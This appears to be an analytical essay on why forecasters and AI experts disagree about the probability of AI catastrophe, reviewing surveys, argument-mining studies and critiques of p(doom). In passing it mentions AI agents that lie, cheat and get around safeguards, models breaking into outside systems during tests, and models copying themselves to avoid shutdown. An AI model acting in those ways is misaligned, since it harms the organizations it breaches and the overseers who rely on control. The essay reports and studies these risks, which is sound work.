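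Superforecasters therefore don't give low probabilities to every kind of harm from AI. The panelists most often expected a disaster of this size to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Infrastructure has often failed without AI, so someone who starts from base rates has good reason to expect it to fail with AI too. In contrast, no technology has killed 800 million people within five years. These answers fit the idea that starting from base rates lowers estimates mainly for unprecedented events. But superforecasters could also have given the same answers because they had more faith in people's ability to stop a disaster from growing.

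### Agreement about dates

Experts' and superforecasters' views on timing are easier to compare. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Their median dates, assuming it happens, were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

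These dates can seem more certain than they are. With an 80% chance that the panel will agree at all this century, a median date of 2050 that assumes it will agree means only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

On one measure, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. They thought AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030.

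Superforecasters also changed their minds more than experts did. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them shrank by about half. This is fairly good evidence that people changed their minds, because the same people answered both times. Most individual changes were small, though, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

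Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

Some forecasters who are more worried about AI have moved their expected dates for AGI both later and earlier. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved theirs later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

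Forecasters can agree about when AI will reach certain capabilities and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. The 2023 groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100, but their final estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. The 2026 panel's superforecasters also seem to have remained less worried than the experts. About 70% of them expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive overall, compared with 57.5% of experts. This is only weak evidence, because someone can expect AI to be good for the country and still see a small chance of catastrophe.

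### Have low forecasters moved since the summer of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. This should matter to skeptics who objected to theory without real examples. But the panel's survey about catastrophe closed on June 10, before these disclosures, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's estimate.

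Some people who were already worried have become more so. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for many years, now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind is little evidence about the views of people who distrust such arguments.

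Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their support for this doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study thought even a 1% risk was high, so a person could support slowing down without raising their estimate.

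The panel's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030. Other figures from 2026 look far higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If these 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least 85%.

Most of this difference probably comes from the word "catastrophic". International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which seems to describe the same study, defines the term as something that harms humanity or causes a million deaths. The panel's threshold is more than 800 times as many deaths. The study doesn't show that experts had suddenly become much more worried.

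### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what people say in public when nobody is asking them for a probability. *Why They Disagree* (2026) analyzes nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

They used language models to summarize what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then identify each conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, value judgments and definitions. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

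To study existential risk, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a root if it didn't depend on any other conflict.

The two columns below compare the roots with the premises the speakers used. They would match if people were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

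| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what AI will do and what will cause what, and much less about known facts or about what would be good or bad. The small remainder of their disagreements concerned definitions. Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 follow-up study reached a similar conclusion after months of discussion.

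The results also provide a rough test of whether the two sides reason differently. If pessimists trust long theoretical arguments and optimists rely on the historical record, pessimists should use more premises, and a larger share of those premises should be causal. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, only 7% more than the 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length. Within a topic, the two sides used a similar mix of premise types.

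The optimists about existential risk also had theories, which counts against a simple division between people who use theory and people who use history. One of their common arguments was that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Like many of the arguments the low forecasters wrote in 2022, this one uses a mechanism to support a low estimate.

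However, the coding can't show whether a fact is used as a base rate. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of the optimists, argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to new technologies. The models classed this as a fact, and they did the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. But LeCun was using past technologies as a reference class, while Yudkowsky was describing a detail of the present case. Two people could use equal numbers of facts even if one relied on the outside view and the other on the inside view.

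The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, answered a different question and relied on a different record. He argued that controlling a superintelligent AI forever would be like keeping extremely complex software free of bugs forever. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever managed this with complex software, which gives a base rate of zero and supports pessimism. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed partly about which record to use, because Yampolskiy thought a history of recoverable mistakes was no guide to a danger that allows no second chance. The models classed this as a disagreement about facts.

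The coding also misses disagreements about what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, dismissed arguments for existential risk because he thought nobody could test them. Koçak and colleagues compared his argument with Yudkowsky's and concluded that the two men disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. The models had classified the roots of this disagreement under facts and causes. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about valid grounds for belief. If skeptics and concerned people differ mainly in the evidence they trust, that difference could be spread across several types in the table.

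The models may also have made the two sides look more alike. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and the models added premises that made the speaker's argument coherent. Someone who simply trusted the record might then appear to have a causal theory that a model had added.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. That is reassuring, but the sample wasn't fresh, because the arguments came from the same 30 summaries in which the students had found problems with an earlier version. The students also didn't check the later decisions about where two speakers disagreed.

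The contrast between precedent and theory is clearer in the podcast's arguments about jobs. Optimists often said that earlier automation had created enough new work to replace what it destroyed. Some pessimists replied that AI can take over thinking itself, so the old pattern won't hold. Precedent favors the optimists on employment and the skeptics on AI catastrophe, since humanity has survived so far. People may cite precedent because it supports their side, rather than because they trust it on every subject. Comparing the same guests' arguments across many subjects could help distinguish these explanations.

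### Asking the models themselves

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' estimates of AI risk. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models make new forecasts every week. The headline figures are the medians of the forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

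On September 10, the AI models' median forecasts of AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The medians are higher than those of the 2026 panel's experts but very close to those of the tournament's AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that a model matched superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark, ForecastBench, in July. If skill at ordinary forecasting by itself led to low estimates of AI catastrophe, these models would probably have given lower estimates.

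These forecasts are weak evidence about the true risk, though. The four models probably learned from much of the same text, so their forecasts aren't independent. They can also find published estimates online, including the tournament's, and may have partly copied them. Like the superforecasters, the models earned their reputation on questions that people could soon check.

It's hard to tell from these figures how much the models rely on base rates, but a forecast on another subject gives some idea of how AI forecasters reason. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The system appealed to the record, citing 50 years of failed vaccine efforts. It also listed several things that would all have to happen, including successful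 drug trials, widespread adoption and a way to measure the result.

That answer combines the outside view with a conjunctive argument, and both lowered the estimate because the system treated people continuing to get colds as the default. The models' estimates of AI catastrophe may likewise depend on whether they treat human survival as the default, and human forecasters seem to disagree about that too.

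AI forecasters also seem to share human forecasters' difficulty in predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, in September. The forecast was close to what the historical record would suggest. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven between 2001 and 2025, so Laplace's rule gives 2/27, or about 7%, for a solution by anyone in the following year. But that record included almost no years in which AI could have helped much.

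The models' conditional forecasts need extra caution. If AI capabilities grew faster over the next six months than each model predicted, the combined estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. According to Alexander, the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

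AI models allow an experiment that would be difficult to run with people. Researchers could ask the same model to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe hundreds of times, without access to its earlier answers, and randomly instruct it to start either from base rates or from a causal account. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the instruction changes that model's estimate, though people might respond differently.

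## Does distrust of both methods call for a low number or for none?

Some people distrust both base rates and arguments from mechanism when the subject is AI, and think nobody should give a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against governments acting on such probabilities, though they don't mind if researchers or companies estimate them. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If a government stopped a company from releasing an AI model openly because of a 10% risk of extinction, the company could fairly ask where the 10% came from.

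### Past frequency, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic. One is to count past cases, as insurers do. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for setting prices. They think the method fails for AI because the reference class problem is too severe. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

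Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests then help them work out how big an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

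That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers." In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' rationales and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, without quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough to make a forecaster believable on a very different kind of question. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections, for example, would not be believable on alien landings. They also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%,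 it would take about a trillion questions for the more accurate forecaster to reliably get the better Brier score.

The trillion figure depends on that even spread, which makes only one question in a hundred about a rare event. Someone looking for this bias would ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be fairly good evidence of exaggeration, since there would be only a 5% chance of that result if the forecasts were right. Researchers could therefore detect the bias, but the 300 events would have to be about other subjects, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill carries over to AI would remain.

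### Are the published numbers too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. One reason they give is self-selection, which could affect forecasters as well as AI experts if people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also point to the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happens. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range.

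The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Their overall probability should be about 1%, even though they think the risk is most likely far smaller. Reporting 1% doesn't exaggerate their view, because it accounts for the chance they give to the higher risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that people who want governments to restrict AI are the ones who must defend their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. Listing only upward biases will always make the estimates look too high.

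### A die with three hidden sides

Rejecting someone's reasons for an estimate of 10% isn't a reason to estimate 0.01%. In the trust-weighting formula, distrusting the argument only moves the estimate toward the base rate, so a person who also distrusts base rates has no number to move toward. To get a low number, they also need to assume that things will turn out safely unless there is good evidence otherwise.

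An example about a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how much this premise matters. You have seen three sides of the die, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. How likely is a star?

Lohn distinguishes belief from plausibility using a six-sided die with one side known to have a star, two known to be blank and three hidden. Belief is how strongly the evidence supports rolling a star, which is 1/6. Plausibility is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, which is 4/6, because the hidden sides could also have stars. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. To get a single probability, you have to assume something about the hidden sides.

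| Assumption about the three hidden sides | Chance of a star |
|---|---|
| All are blank | 17% |
| Stars are as common as on the sides you've seen | 33% |
| Each is equally likely to be blank or have a star | 42% |
| All have stars | 67% |

With AI, most of the evidence may be missing. Lohn shows that the concerned group's starting median of 25% in the 2023 study could mean very different things. The evidence might be complete and give catastrophe a 25% chance. Or belief in catastrophe might be 0.1%, belief in safety 0.3%, and the remaining 99.6% ignorance. Lohn calculates probability from the known part alone, so the second case also gives 25% (0.1 out of 0.4). But someone with that little evidence would say 0.1% if they assumed that everything unknown was safe, and 99.7% if they assumed that it all led to catastrophe.

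The skeptics and the concerned group could even have had the same belief in catastrophe. In Lohn's example, both groups have a belief of 0.05%, but the skeptics have much more evidence for safety and admit to much less ignorance. The skeptics' probability would then be 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%. Nobody asked the participants questions that would test this, but Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

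Lohn acknowledges that these ranges still depend on judgment, because experts have to guess how strong the evidence is. The methods for combining several experts' answers can also give very different results. In one of his examples, two experts give catastrophe 15% and 20%, and neither admits any ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of 4.2% and another gives 32%. Readers who look at only one end of a range can also be misled, and he notes that ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high plausibilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

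### Who thinks the default is safe?

Some people decline to give a number even though they don't think the risk is low. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, because the stakes are so high. He notes that if their work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation requires a guess about how much the work would help, but not about the size of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, also objects to quoting a probability of doom, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

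Others go from distrusting numbers to expecting safety, sometimes without saying why. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes a 2018 passage in which Pinker, a psychologist, wrote that risk assessments "fall apart when they deal with highly improbable events in complex systems." He concluded that a stated probability for such an event mostly measures the assessor's confidence. But calling the events highly improbable is already an estimate. Pinker remains skeptical of AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

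Each side can choose its own default. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic replied that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is tiny, far below 1%, so anyone who expects it soon needs evidence. The critic assumes that the world will go on without superintelligence until there is a good reason to think otherwise. That is a real argument for a low number, though recent progress in AI has made it harder to accept.

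Narayanan and Kapoor have given their own reasons for expecting safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they repeat that AI risk probabilities lack a sound basis. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Before those measurements, however, 2% was a sensible estimate, and a risk can be speculative in this sense without being small.

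Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because of how organizations adopt technology. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. An AI that only pretended to be safe could pass such tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on protections outside the system. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track."

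They may be right, but these are inside-view arguments about how developers and AI systems will behave. If theory is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support an estimate near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice depends on the same optimism. In the 2024 essay, they recommend policies that help whether the risk is large or small, which fits with refusing to give a number. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter asked how they could know that if the forecasts were so unreliable. In 2025, they recommended cautiously promoting competition and open AI models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It would be hard to choose that trade-off without a view about how likely such an AI is.

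*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) relies less on a safe default. It argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other policies, especially when less restrictive measures could work. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time, and the paper favors government spending on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets instead. Someone who thought the risk was high could still accept this argument.

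### What is a number for?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from someone in that job sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that no data supported the figure. Both objections apply equally to an estimate of 0.01% from someone in the same job.

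The economist and journalist Tim Harford asks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) what such forecasts are meant to achieve. Since nobody could check afterwards whether a forecast of everyone's death was right, he sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and might use to learn about the larger risk.

He also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of catastrophe still wouldn't know which dangers to prepare for.

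Harford wonders whether trading estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that it can be, because asking people what they believe leads naturally to asking why. The 2023 study gives this some support, since participants' estimates showed much less disagreement about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute gives a more basic reason for stating numbers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he says that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, usually without saying so. Members of Congress who hold hearings on AI risk, for example, assume that the risk is big enough to discuss. Published estimates give people something to disagree with, and researchers can repeat the survey to track how opinion changes, as economists have done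 with inflation forecasts for decades. Karger doesn't claim that the numbers are accurate. He says that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers find an explanation easier to use than an unexplained number.

A decision can imply odds that the decision-maker never states. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that a government values at $1,000 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1%. But it might reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would work, or because it thinks the rule would wrongly limit people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor give both reasons, so we can't infer their odds from their opposition to restrictions alone.

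Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to them directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words like "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer ones that people interpret very differently. She also rejects the idea that forecasts of unusual events are worthless. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news articles contradicted one another, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 70%. That forecast was useful, but new evidence about the invasion was arriving every week and the outcome was known within months.

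One of Hickman's other examples unintentionally supports her case. She imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would worry them, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

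### Waiting for scientific evidence

Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI, but she has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concerns do. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumors, even ones that would help someone guess who is guilty, because people are biased and strict rules protect against abuse. Science has similarly strict rules about evidence. Cotra thinks that if governments relaxed them, they would probably produce vaccine bans and other bad policies rather than careful regulation of AI.

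But the rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks a scientific consensus took about 80 more years. His argument was speculative but broadly right. She describes the arguments about superintelligence as speculative in the same sense. That is a reason not to treat them as established, but it is no reason to think they are false.

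Researchers may not have that much time with AI, because people are using a new generation of it before the previous one can be properly measured. Cotra describes a randomized experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. An attempt to repeat it with tools from late 2025 failed because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out or changed which tasks they did.

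Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards. Researchers can now study real AI agents that lie, cheat and get around safeguards, whereas fifteen years ago they could only speculate about them. Fast AI progress also produces evidence faster than climate change did. But she thinks there is a serious chance that meeting the usual standards of evidence will take too long and that people will die as a result. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the danger is far enough away, so a government that waits is also relying on a forecast.

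## Is the difference one of belief or of method?

Two people can give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe because they believe different things about AI or because they judge evidence differently. Agreeing on the facts should bring their estimates together if the difference is one of belief. If it is one of method, the same facts should move their estimates by different amounts, or even in opposite directions, and much of the gap should remain.

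In an example invented by Rosenberg and colleagues, the difference is entirely one of belief. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob gives it a 1% chance, but both put the chance of doom at 60% if it does. Alice's overall estimate of doom is therefore about 60% and Bob's is about 1%. If AGI arrives, Bob's estimate rises to 60% and they no longer disagree.

Suppose instead that Alice and Bob both expect AGI and have read the same careful argument that it would escape human control. Neither finds a mistake in the argument. Alice raises her estimate of catastrophe a great deal, but Bob hardly changes his, because he has seen many careful arguments about the future turn out wrong. This is a difference of method, and the arrival of AGI wouldn't settle it, because both already expected it. Bob's caution is part of his epistemic style, his standing habit of trusting some kinds of evidence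 and argument more than others.

### Isn't a method just another belief?

A Bayesian will object that Bob's caution is itself a belief. Suppose he and Alice both start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Alice thinks people would be 20 times as likely to come up with an argument this good if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Bob thinks clever people can build arguments this good for almost any alarming claim, so he puts the ratio at 1.2. Bayes' rule then raises Alice's estimate to 17% and Bob's to 1.2%.

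They applied the same rule to the same fact. Their apparent difference in method is a disagreement about how often arguments of this kind are right, and one of their estimates is closer to the truth.

I think this objection is sound, and it means that unequal reactions to a fact can't by themselves show a difference in method. But it is still useful to distinguish beliefs about AI from beliefs about arguments, because different evidence bears on each. If Bob doubts long theoretical arguments in general, he should be just as hard to persuade when they are about pandemics or the economy, and how often such arguments have been right in the past would be relevant to his view. If he doubts them only when they are about AI, his doubt reflects a belief about AI.

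People also differ in method because, unlike an ideal Bayesian, they use what comes to mind rather than everything they know. Seymour Fox's forecast for Kahneman's textbook changed only because Kahneman asked him a different question. Some forecasters may likewise give low estimates of AI risk because they start with precedents and never get to mechanisms, or high ones because they start with mechanisms and never get to precedents. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap in the 2023 study, because participants spent eight weeks on the other side's questions and could state that side's arguments well.

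### Should they have ended up agreeing?

Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look strange. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about actions that any one member of a group can take alone, describes the theorem. Rational Bayesians with the same priors must have the same estimates once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This is because a rational person's estimate is evidence about what that person has seen. If Alice and Bob started with the same view, but Alice's estimate is now 25% and Bob's is different, Bob should conclude that she knows something he doesn't, and adjust. Alice should do the same with his estimate, and both should continue until neither can learn anything more from the other's.

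The two groups in 2023 knew each other's estimates, but their final estimates still differed by a factor of about 170, so at least one of these assumptions failed. The paper mentions doubts about how far the theorem applies to real disputes, especially because people may not have identical priors. These two groups had different priors, since the skeptics started from the survival of humanity and the concerned started from the species that humans had displaced.

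Philosophers have long disagreed about whether both starting points can be reasonable. Some hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one reasonable estimate. Others think people have to weigh evidence by some standard, and that more than one standard is acceptable. William James, for example, distinguished wanting to believe what is true from wanting to avoid believing what is false. Someone who fears falling for a false alarm and someone who fears missing a real one might accept different claims on the same evidence.

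Differences in how much people fear missing a disaster could explain why one person calls AI an emergency and another doesn't. They explain differences in probability estimates less well, because fearing a disaster doesn't make it more likely.

Philosophers also ask what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally likely to be right. A popular answer is that both should move toward the other's view. But people who disagree about every step of a long argument have a reason to doubt that they are peers, so each can keep discounting the other's view. One skeptic did defer a little, doubling their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 to 0.02% because most other participants' estimates were higher. A skeptic at 0.12% who saw even a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% was the better estimate would have ended at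 about 1%. Few skeptics moved nearly that far, which suggests that they gave the other group's judgment very little weight on this question.

### Putting a number on a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out which facts would resolve the disagreement. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The organizers then calculated what those answers implied about the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

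They judged the questions with two measures. One is value of information, the average amount the answer would move one person's estimate, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change the estimate but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. For example, a person might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030 at 35%. This person would raise their risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's value of information is only about 2% of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

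Value of discrimination measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they both knew the answer to a question. It is negative if knowing the answer would make them disagree more. Both measures use a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Blake and Yael were the median pair.

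| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, as things stood | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To get an average, the organizers needed a single probability that the evaluators would find the abilities. They took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then

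0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give a drop of 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.5. The small difference seems to arise because they measured the disagreement on their logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and 5.35% of 22.7 is 1.2.

If the evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would come closer to agreeing only if the evaluators found nothing, because Yael's worry would then fall toward Blake's level.

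Even the small expected drop in the gap depends on whose forecast of the evaluations is right. A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to move in a known direction, and Yael's two conditional estimates, weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, average to the original 22.9%. The expected gap stays at 22.7 percentage points if 31.5% is the right chance, but falls by nearly two points if Blake's 15% is right. The expected convergence comes entirely from their different predictions about what the evaluators will find. This is a disagreement about AI, and it accounts for very little of the gap between them.

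If two people differed only in their beliefs about a near-term event, learning whether it happened would settle most of their disagreement. In another invented case, two people put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%, but agree that it is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Learning whether AI did so would remove over 99% of the disagreement that any question could remove, compared with about 5% for Blake and Yael.

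Some pairs were much closer to the invented case. Flint, a skeptic, gave the evaluators a 1% chance of finding the abilities, whereas Riley, from the concerned group, gave them 55%. Because these predictions were so different and can be checked, learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement. The mix of belief and method therefore seems to vary a good deal between pairs, and a statement about "the groups" leaves out this variation.

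### Why didn't any question do better?

No question due to resolve by 2030 removed more than a small part of the disagreement for the median pair. We would expect this if the groups differed in method, but there are at least three other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that 2030 is too early to settle the disagreement, because two people could disagree only about what AI systems will be like in 2080.

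Skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds, whatever method they used. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for this by scoring each question as a percentage of the most that a given person could learn from any question. The median skeptic's best question scored 9.5% and the median concerned participant's scored 5.3%, so the skeptics were not unusually closed to evidence.

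The participants considered the questions one at a time. If ten independent questions each removed 5% of a disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. Real questions about AI overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

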